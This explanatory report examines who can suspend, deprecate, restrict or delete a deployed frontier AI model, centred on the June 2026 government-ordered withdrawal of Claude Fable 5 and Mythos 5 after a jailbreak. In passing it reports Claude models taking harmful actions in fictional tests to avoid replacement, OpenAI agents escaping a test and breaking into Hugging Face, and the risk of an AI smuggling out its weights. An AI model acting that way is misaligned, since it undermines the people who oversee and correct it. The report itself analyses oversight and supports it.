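# Who Can Actually Shut Down a Deployed Frontier AI Model

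## What shutting down a deployed model can mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. At the end of 2026, these include Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI and Gemini 4 Neon from Google. Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer deploys a model by letting people outside the company use it, usually over the internet and for money.

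"Shutting down" a deployed model can mean four things. In a suspension, the developer switches the model off for everyone but can switch it on again. In a deprecation, the developer retires the model on a planned date, usually keeping the weights. In an access restriction, the developer withdraws the model from only some users, countries or uses. Weight deletion means destroying every copy of the weights so that nobody can bring the model back. A company that could suspend a model in an afternoon may have no reliable way to delete every copy of its weights, so who can shut a model down depends on the kind of shutdown.

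In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on July 1.

### From a user's request to the data centre

Suppose a customer types a question into the help window on a shop's website. The shop, or the software firm that built the window, controls the first step because it chose which model answers and can switch to another.

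The window then sends the question to an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another, along with a key that identifies the shop's account. Whoever operates the API can reject the key, cap the number of requests, or filter the text going in and coming out. If the request passes, it goes to servers that hold a copy of the weights and compute the answer. Those servers are in a data centre that the developer owns or, often, rents. The compute provider, the company that owns or rents out the data centre and its chips, can cut the power.

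Who operates the middle of this chain depends on the route. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's running list of retirements, includes its own API among the platforms it operates, along with Microsoft Foundry and one service each on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Amazon and Google operate two other routes to the same models, Amazon Bedrock and a Google-managed service, and set their own retirement dates there. According to the data-protection documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the Bedrock team copies a developer's model software into accounts that the team owns and runs, and the developer has no access to those accounts. Anthropic can therefore stop answering requests on its own platforms while Amazon's servers continue to answer them.

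*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of what governments and companies can control at the moment a model is used, treats it as basic that the developer that trains a model is often not the company that serves it, and that the user is a third party. Any of the three may misbehave, and any of them may have to cooperate.

All of this describes a hosted model, whose weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Most of the chain no longer applies to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can run the model on their own machines, so there is no account to close. AWS, for instance, will retire the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 from Bedrock in March 2027, but people who have downloaded it can keep running it.

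### Formal and practical authority

A court, a regulator or a board of directors may have formal authority, which is a right in law, contract or company rules to order a shutdown. A judge with the right to order a deletion may still have no way to find the copies. Practical authority is the ability to make the shutdown happen in time and last, without anyone refusing, evading or overruling it. An engineer with the right passwords may be able to stop a model in minutes, even without the right to do so.

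Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent. Where a stop had been possible and nobody made one, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps). Machine coding of incident reports is imprecise, and most of these incidents did not involve frontier models being withdrawn from the market. Still, the split is a reason to doubt that either a new law or a better off switch would be enough on its own.

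Four tests help in judging a claim to practical authority. The first is speed, the time between the decision and the last answered request. The second is reach, how many of the routes and copies the stop covers. The third is reversibility, since a stop that others can easily undo is weak, but people will hesitate to order one that can never be undone. The fourth is who could refuse to carry out the order at each step, and who could overrule it afterwards.

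### Suspension

In a suspension the servers stop answering, and that is all. The weights stay in storage.

The developer can withdraw a model from every platform it operates, a cloud company can withdraw it from its own platform, and a compute provider can crudely cut off access by disconnecting the machines. Withdrawal can be very fast. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. It also cautions that both were so new that hardly anyone had built on them, and that companies may be less willing to pull a model on which many other products depend.

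Users need not get any notice. The published notice periods cover planned retirements, and OpenAI says its own apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline." Restoring a model is also easy, at least technically. Fable 5 returned to general use 19 days after the June order, once Anthropic had trained a new filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the government to act.

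A suspended model therefore still exists and is ready to run. The developer's staff can keep using it internally unless the order covers them too (the June directive did cover Anthropic's foreign employees). A thief can still steal it. A partner cloud provider can keep serving it if nobody has told the provider about the suspension or if the provider disagrees with it. A suspension prevents most misuse by the public, but it leaves much of the risk that someone will steal the weights or that the model itself will behave dangerously inside the company.

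### Deprecation

Nearly all the shutdowns users encounter are deprecations, in which developers retire old models to make room for new ones. Anthropic explains in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. Anthropic calls a model "deprecated" from the announcement until the end date and "retired" afterwards, while OpenAI calls the final state "shutdown". Requests to the model start to fail on the end date.

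How much warning customers get depends on the company and the kind of model. The table lists stated policies alongside recent cases. Its sources are Anthropic's and OpenAI's deprecation pages, Google's Gemini API change log, AWS's *Model lifecycle* for models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* for older ones.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | A recent case |
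|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: September 30 to November 30, 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | Varies from model to model | Gemini 2.0 Flash: February 18 to June 1, 2026; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: February 26 to March 9, 2026 |
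| AWS (Bedrock, newer models) | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms instead |
| AWS (Bedrock, older models) | 6 months | Claude Sonnet 4.5: October 8, 2026 to April 8, 2027 |

Companies do not always keep to the long end of these ranges. On October 8, 2026, Google announced the deprecation of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was less than two months old, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day. An app built on the old model would have kept working, but with answers from the new one. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that GPT-4o would leave its API, which appears to be half the minimum for a generally available model. Someone complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

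A model's end date can also differ between customers, and a retired model can keep serving some paying customers out of public view. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives February 13, 2026 for most ChatGPT users and April 3 for business customers who had built their own assistants on GPT-4o, while developers using the API have until January 14, 2027. After that, OpenAI may in some cases sell a developer dedicated capacity for continued access. AWS also allows for a private arrangement between a customer and the model's developer after a model's end of life.

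This long record shows that developers can end a service on a date they choose, when a better model is ready to take over and customers have had weeks or months to move. In an emergency, developers can't choose the date or give customers that much notice, and the replacement may have the same flaw. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company may have to pull earlier versions as well if it cannot tell whether going back would help. A partner cloud that runs four months behind is convenient in a planned deprecation, but in an emergency that delay would leave the model available after the developer had shut it down elsewhere.

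Six months' notice before a shutdown is for the customers' sake. The machines could stop running the model the same day.

### Access restriction

An access restriction leaves the model running but changes who may use it, or for what. Companies often restrict access, mostly for routine reasons. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users to save capacity. Other restrictions are for safety. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 generally but Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners, according to its help page on models that need extra safeguards. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that Google offers versions of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work only to approved customers.

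The API operator can impose an access restriction without notice, about as fast as it can change account settings, and can lift it just as quickly. This is possible only if the operator already has the information it needs to identify the affected users. The June 2026 order was formally an access restriction, but it became a suspension because Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from everyone else. A company that wants to be able to comply with a narrow order has to build a way to identify those users before it receives the order.

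Unapproved users can also get past restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues note that some people use the model through other companies' apps, and the developer may be unable to identify them. The shop in the earlier example has an approved account, but its customers could be anyone. In one of the paper's imagined emergencies, a company considers cutting off everyone except a list of trusted customers, but decides against it because the attackers could break into the trusted accounts and continue from there.

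### Weight deletion

Deletion is the only form of shutdown that removes the model itself. Anyone who holds a copy can erase it, and a court or an agency might order them to. Erasing a file is quick, but finding every backup, every copy on a partner's servers and any stolen copy is slow, and proving that none is left may be impossible. Once every copy is gone, the only way back is to train a new model, which is very expensive and won't produce quite the same one. There is no customary notice period for deletion, and users would see no difference if the model was already off.

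In November 2025, Anthropic publicly committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. That wording still stood in October 2026, and Anthropic repeated the commitment on its deprecation page in early December, adding that it hopes to make past models publicly available again one day. It gives several reasons: some Claude models took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced; some users are attached to particular models; researchers want to study old ones; and, most speculatively by the company's own account, the models might have morally relevant interests. The commitment covers only storing the weights and does not oblige Anthropic to let anybody use them.

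Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised Anthropic's plan to preserve model weights as going beyond anything seen at other AI labs. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, argued that if a model turned out to be severely dangerous, for example in building biological weapons, keeping its weights might be "unacceptably reckless", since an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise. This seems right, but the commitment has no exception for such a case. Adding one would have little downside for Anthropic, though it might weaken the reassurance that the promise is supposed to give to the models. Suspending or deprecating a model fits Anthropic's stated plans, but deleting one would break its promise.

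### Deployment corrections

Graded responses to a dangerous model owe much to a 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. At that time, most safety work focused on testing models before release. They asked what a developer should do if the tests missed something, or if users found ways to make a released model more capable than it was when tested. They borrowed heavily from a list of safety controls that Toby Shevlane and colleagues had published earlier that year, and sorted the developer's options into five groups.

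The mildest measures restrict particular users, through blocklists or lists of approved customers. The next ones cap how often people can use the model, limit its abilities (such as by filtering its outputs or making it lose track of long conversations), or limit what people may use it for. The last group is shutdown, which has four variants: removing the model from the market, powering off the relevant part of the data centre, decommissioning (destroying the model's data or hardware), and a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves the model's return.

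In this report's terms, the first four groups are access restrictions. Market removal and powering off are suspensions, the moratorium is a condition for ending a suspension, and decommissioning can include deleting the weights. The scheme does not include deprecation, which suggests that deprecation has little to do with emergencies.

The argument for having grades of shutdown is that a company with a dozen smaller tools is more likely to act early than one that can only turn the model off. Shutting down a widely used model can break customers' products, send those customers to a competitor and, in some industries, put lives at risk, so a company with no other option will hesitate to do it.

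Most of the paper is about preparation. It recommends that developers decide in advance which events trigger which response, and write into their contracts that they may restrict the service. They should also agree on a fallback with safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. This could be an older model, ordinary software, or people. O'Brien and colleagues don't prescribe who should have the authority to act. They ask how much of the decision should be automatic, how binding the plan should be, and whether several people should each be able to trigger a stop, as any worker on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord. They limit their proposals to hosted models, and call such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open ones.

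Companies have since adopted many of these tools, though not necessarily because of this paper. They now routinely limit access to the models with the strongest cybersecurity skills to lists of approved customers. Fable 5 launched with filters that diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, which combines an ability limit with a fallback. OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance works like the contract clause that O'Brien and colleagues wanted, and AWS has adopted the same exception for GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the moment of use, and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial production.

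That figure depends on Ansari's ratings, which assume that the company serving the model cooperates and that the user has low or moderate skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a state running the model itself.

The part of the scheme about who decides has been adopted much less widely. Perez reviewed forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that seven contain binding requirements to be able to stop an AI system. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

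### One model, four ways

The table compares Anthropic's retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, with three hypothetical alternatives for the same day.

| Form | What happens on November 30 | Who can still use the model on December 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecation (the real case) | Anthropic ends service on the platforms it operates | Existing Bedrock customers, until April 8, 2027; Anthropic itself |
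| Suspension | Anthropic stops answering requests and asks its cloud partners to do the same | Anthropic itself; customers of any partner that has not yet acted |
| Access restriction | Anthropic limits the model to a list of approved organisations | Those organisations, and anyone who gets in through their accounts; customers of any partner that does not apply the same list |
| Weight deletion | Anthropic and its partners erase their copies | Nobody, if they found every copy |

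In the real case, many people kept access. Businesses that called Anthropic's own API got error messages, but a business that had recently used Sonnet 4.5 through Bedrock might have noticed no change on December 1. Bedrock customers will probably pay more from January 8, when AWS moves the model into what it calls extended access, and they have to stop using it there by April.

In the hypothetical suspension, Anthropic depends on its partners to shut the model down anywhere beyond its own platforms. Anthropic has no access to the accounts from which Bedrock serves its models, so AWS would have to switch the model off there. AWS would very likely agree quickly if Anthropic asked, but the model would keep answering questions on Bedrock until AWS acted.

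Deletion is the hardest form of shutdown to picture in practice. AWS lists Sonnet 4.5 in 31 regions, and in each region where Bedrock operates, it keeps one deployment account per model developer. Some regions may only forward requests to others, so the number of copies could be well below 31. Either way, Anthropic would have to rely on Amazon's account of what was deleted.

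## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone three days after releasing them, and most customers had to wait to regain access until the US Commerce Department withdrew its order. The case gives some support to every competing answer to the question of who can shut down a frontier model.

### The quarrel before the release

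Anthropic had treated this family of models as dangerous from the start. In April it gave the first of them, Mythos, to only 12 companies, because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, the companies were meant to repair their own systems before hackers got hold of anything similar. By early June about 200 firms had access (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

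*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved 111 new organisations for that list, many of them overseas, and then heard from Anthropic that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration threatened export controls over the firm, though a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut it off without needing a threat. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. So officials were discussing the measure they used on June 12 before anyone at Amazon had found a problem with the public model.

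Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over risky requests. Much of the later argument depends on this design. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, while getting past them at a single harmless point would provide little that other models didn't already offer.

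### Amazon's report and the Friday deadline

Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, expressed concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

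Other reports suggest that the alarm did not reach the Treasury almost by accident, as that account implies. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, points out that it is unclear whether the tests were Amazon's own idea, because a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

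One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern time call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The deadline came before the formal order and passed at about 2:30 with both models still online. In several calls that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him that this was a bad decision.

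At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Both models were off by about 10 p.m.

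Anthropic resisted a request for much of the day, then complied with an order in under five hours. It still disagreed with the government and said so publicly. The obvious difference between the request and the order is that refusing the order was a crime.

### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product, with immediate effect. The letter did not order Anthropic to shut anything down. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the power novel, and an Anthropic customer has challenged it in court.

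US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so giving it to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to France. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, and it had no reliable way to check that in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the episode. By Anthropic's own figure, the recalled model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

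This explains the withdrawal of Fable 5 better than that of Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos 5, and there were few enough to list. But even American banks and software companies employ foreign nationals, and the order covered them as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Two weeks later the government addressed this problem by exempting the foreign employees of approved organisations.

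No public record shows whether officials realised that a rule about foreigners would turn the models off for Americans too. However, they had asked Anthropic only a few hours earlier to take both models down for everyone, so the result is unlikely to have disappointed them.

The withdrawal also covered cloud platforms, since Anthropic later wrote of re-enabling access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. If Amazon Bedrock had been serving either model, Amazon's staff would have had to complete the withdrawal there.

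### The return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday and that the controls were still in place. The models were still off on June 18, although some websites wrongly give that date for their return. That day, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the "continued unavailability" of the model. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contained twelve questions for the department.

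The restrictions were first eased on Friday, June 26, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. Brown had joined the talks while Amodei kept a distance, which helped, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. Mythos 5 could go to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

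Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because officials could review a list of the hundred or so institutions that would use it and decide whether they trusted each one. They couldn't do that with the general public, so for Fable 5 they had to rely on the safeguards.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 through its own website, apps and developer platform, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow.

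Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

- Government testers get early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- Anthropic notifies officials of significant jailbreaks and shares its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It sets up teams for joint research with the government and supplies computing power for it.
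- It works towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic described some of this as a continuation of work it was already doing, so the items on the list should not all be counted as concessions to the government.

The technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and hands them to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 came back slightly worse for programmers than it had been on June 9.

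### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House AI "czar", gave the government's account in a post on X on June 13. Anthropic gave its account in the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and in the longer post of June 30. The table compares the two accounts and uses unnamed sources for details they leave out.

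| Point in dispute | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak could do | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Sacks) | It turned up a few minor flaws that other public models can also find |
| Whether officials had cleared the release | Anthropic failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity (officials, to Axios) | The government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (a person close to the company, to Reuters) |
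| What the government asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Sacks) | Take both models down within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat (a source, to Axios) |
| What Anthropic answered | Amodei refused (Sacks) | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue (a source, to Axios) |
| Why it ended in an order | A reluctant last resort | "A misunderstanding" |

Anthropic has shown much more of its evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. It reports that when it ran the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

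Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, reached a similar view. She judged that the technique only got the model to do work that defenders need every day, and that blocking it would make the model less useful to them (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

This evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic chose Moussouris and made the comparison with other models itself. Its June 12 statement also did not mention the exploit code that the company acknowledged on June 30. Anthropic wrote that statement within hours of the order, so the omission may have been innocent, but it made the jailbreak sound milder than the later account does.

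The government's best argument concerns Mythos-level abilities rather than Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. If that was the worry, Haiku's ability to write the same exploit does little to address it. Fable 5 had Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards. Outsiders had got past those safeguards at one point within two days, and the next group might get further. Anthropic itself had written that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

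Anthropic's account of the jailbreak that Amazon found is more convincing than the government's. Anthropic has named the models involved in its tests, while the government has published no technical evidence. But comparing one jailbreak's results with what other models can do doesn't settle whether a company should sell a model with those abilities to the public at all.

Anthropic did not withdraw the models when the government asked, but the dispute about who refused what may be partly about wording. Pulling the models was the only way to comply with "fix it or pull it" on Friday afternoon, because nobody could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes. The new classifier arrived more than two weeks later, when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic could have refused to pull the models but been willing to work on a fix, in which case both sides are telling the truth as they see it. A source familiar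 with the administration's thinking gave Axios a harsher account, in which the company first said it would do nothing because the issue was not real.

The White House may also have had a second motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Sacks denied another suspected motive, revenge for the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

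### What remains unpublished

Amazon's report, Lutnick's letters and the list of organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June do not appear to be public, although reporters have seen copies of the letters and quoted them. The accounts of the June 12 calls come from Sacks and from anonymous sources.

The largest gap is the government's own assessment. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and said other departments had conducted no review because none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether the bureau had done the analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's team for testing AI models.

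Anthropic says that CAISI researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. But the public account of CAISI's findings comes from Anthropic, and it is unclear when the tests took place or what the testers told Lutnick before June 12.

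It is also unclear why the government lifted the restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted on June 30 that nobody had explained which changes or assurances led to the decision. The new classifier seems the likely reason for Fable 5's return, but it explains the partial return of Mythos 5 less well, since that model has fewer safeguards by design. The House members had asked Lutnick what the criteria for lifting the order were and who would decide.

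### Who did what

The withdrawal of Fable 5 had four parts, carried out by different people. Saying that "the government shut down Fable 5", or that "Amazon did", describes only one of them.

Amazon and at least five other companies raised the alarm. Amazon had no right to order Anthropic to withdraw a model worldwide, but its chief executive could reach the Treasury Secretary within a day. If Kessler is right that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, Amazon's warning may have affected the timing more than the decision, though events moved so quickly that the warning probably mattered.

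Lutnick ordered the withdrawal in a letter from the Commerce Department, which runs export controls. Bessent had received Jassy's warning and argued with Amodei, but that pressure did not get the models taken down. By the government's own account, the Commerce letter needed no other department's signature.

Anthropic withdrew the models itself, and did so more broadly than the letter required, so no official needed a password or access to a data centre. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the government could have stopped the models if Anthropic had defied the order. The threat of prosecution was enough to secure compliance, at least for a company preparing to list on the stock market.

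Anthropic and the government negotiated the terms of return, but they did not have equal power. Anthropic designed the new classifier and wrote much of the programme for future cooperation, but only the government could lift the licence requirement. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported from the letter that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. After the controls were lifted, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on letting the rest of its Glasswing partners use Mythos 5, though it no longer needed a licence to do so.

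## The view that the developer decides

The government ordered the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's staff took the model offline and later put it back online. People who think the developer holds the real power over a deployed model can cite this as evidence.

The developer runs the service, so it can stop answering requests on its own platforms within minutes and without anyone's permission. It trained the model, tested it before release and watches how people use it, so it should hear of most problems early and know best how serious they are. It is also the only party that routinely shuts models down.

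Outsiders who want a model shut down nearly always have to go through the developer. The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, not to Anthropic's customers. Perez explains that the European Commission can make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, relies on developers. It would require large developers to keep a working way to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

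### Whether the developer should decide

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls this arrangement "frontier-provider sovereignty" and gives the strongest case for it before arguing against it. On this argument, the provider, the company that develops the model, sees dangerous abilities first because it runs the tests and knows its own training methods. If the worry is an irreversible mistake, the decision should rest with whoever can foresee it. A hospital using the model for paperwork has no way to measure the model's knowledge of pathogens.

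Wang objects that this gives the provider "authority without consequence". Suppose an AI agent at a bank is about to send a file to an outside law firm, or to change a setting in a live payment system. The provider sees the command, but the bank knows whether it has approved that law firm and what the new setting might break. The bank will also have to answer to its regulator if something goes wrong. So Wang would leave the final say over such actions with the organisation that deploys the agent.

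Wang scores the two arrangements on six criteria, and the provider scores higher on only one, the ability to see frontier risks. The score shouldn't count for much, because Wang chose the criteria and admits to being closer to one of the competing designs, a system for approving and recording agents' actions, than to most of its rivals. The bank example is convincing without the score.

But this argument is about individual actions and doesn't carry over to shutdowns. A bank that distrusts a model can stop using it, but other customers can keep using it. Wang accepts this limit and says that a provider may deserve "an emergency veto on catastrophic model deployment" and that providers should decide whether to release a dangerous capability at all.

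A version of the objection does apply to shutdowns. Withdrawing a model breaks customers' products, and leaving a dangerous one running may hurt strangers. The developer bears only part of either harm, but it bears the full loss of its own income from a withdrawal. A developer deciding alone will therefore tend to withdraw a model too late rather than too early, at least when the people at risk are not its customers and would find it hard to sue.

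Wang's main example of someone who holds the provider-sovereignty view is Dario Amodei. This is an odd choice, because Anthropic has the power that Wang describes but doesn't defend having it as the ideal. In the essay that Wang cites, Amodei argued for testing and auditing frontier models, and for blocking or reversing a release that falls short. Perez notes that during the June dispute, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a proper statutory process. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

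The premise that the developer knows its model best also looks weaker after the past two years. Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak within two days of the release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed. Developers probably still know more about their models than anyone else does, but outsiders can be the ones to raise the alarm, and then a lot depends on whether the developer believes them.

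### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026, assigns release decisions to the chief executive, Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, though the chief executive could presumably prevail because the officer is an employee.

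The board of directors usually hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses most of the directors. Under the stricter version of the policy in force until February 2026, the two decision-makers had to inform the board and the Trust before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards. Now they report "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

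The current policy is stricter in one situation, when Anthropic argues that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also highlights this change. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in much the same way in June, when it pointed out that other public models could find the same software flaws, but the rule didn't apply because it didn't make that argument in a Risk Report. The rule could still matter in a slower dispute, since this is the obvious argument for a company to make when someone wants it to withdraw a running model.

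The Trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed it to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic. At first the Trust could choose one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. It can now elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public.

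The trustees can't order anyone to turn off a model. They can inform themselves, ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, advise the company, and replace directors. It is also unclear how quickly they would recognise a technical emergency. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems to fit its current membership.

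Just before the share sale completes, Anthropic will issue a single special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share will carry 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, Lichtenberg explains, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. They should do that well enough that an investor couldn't keep a model running or shut it down by voting.

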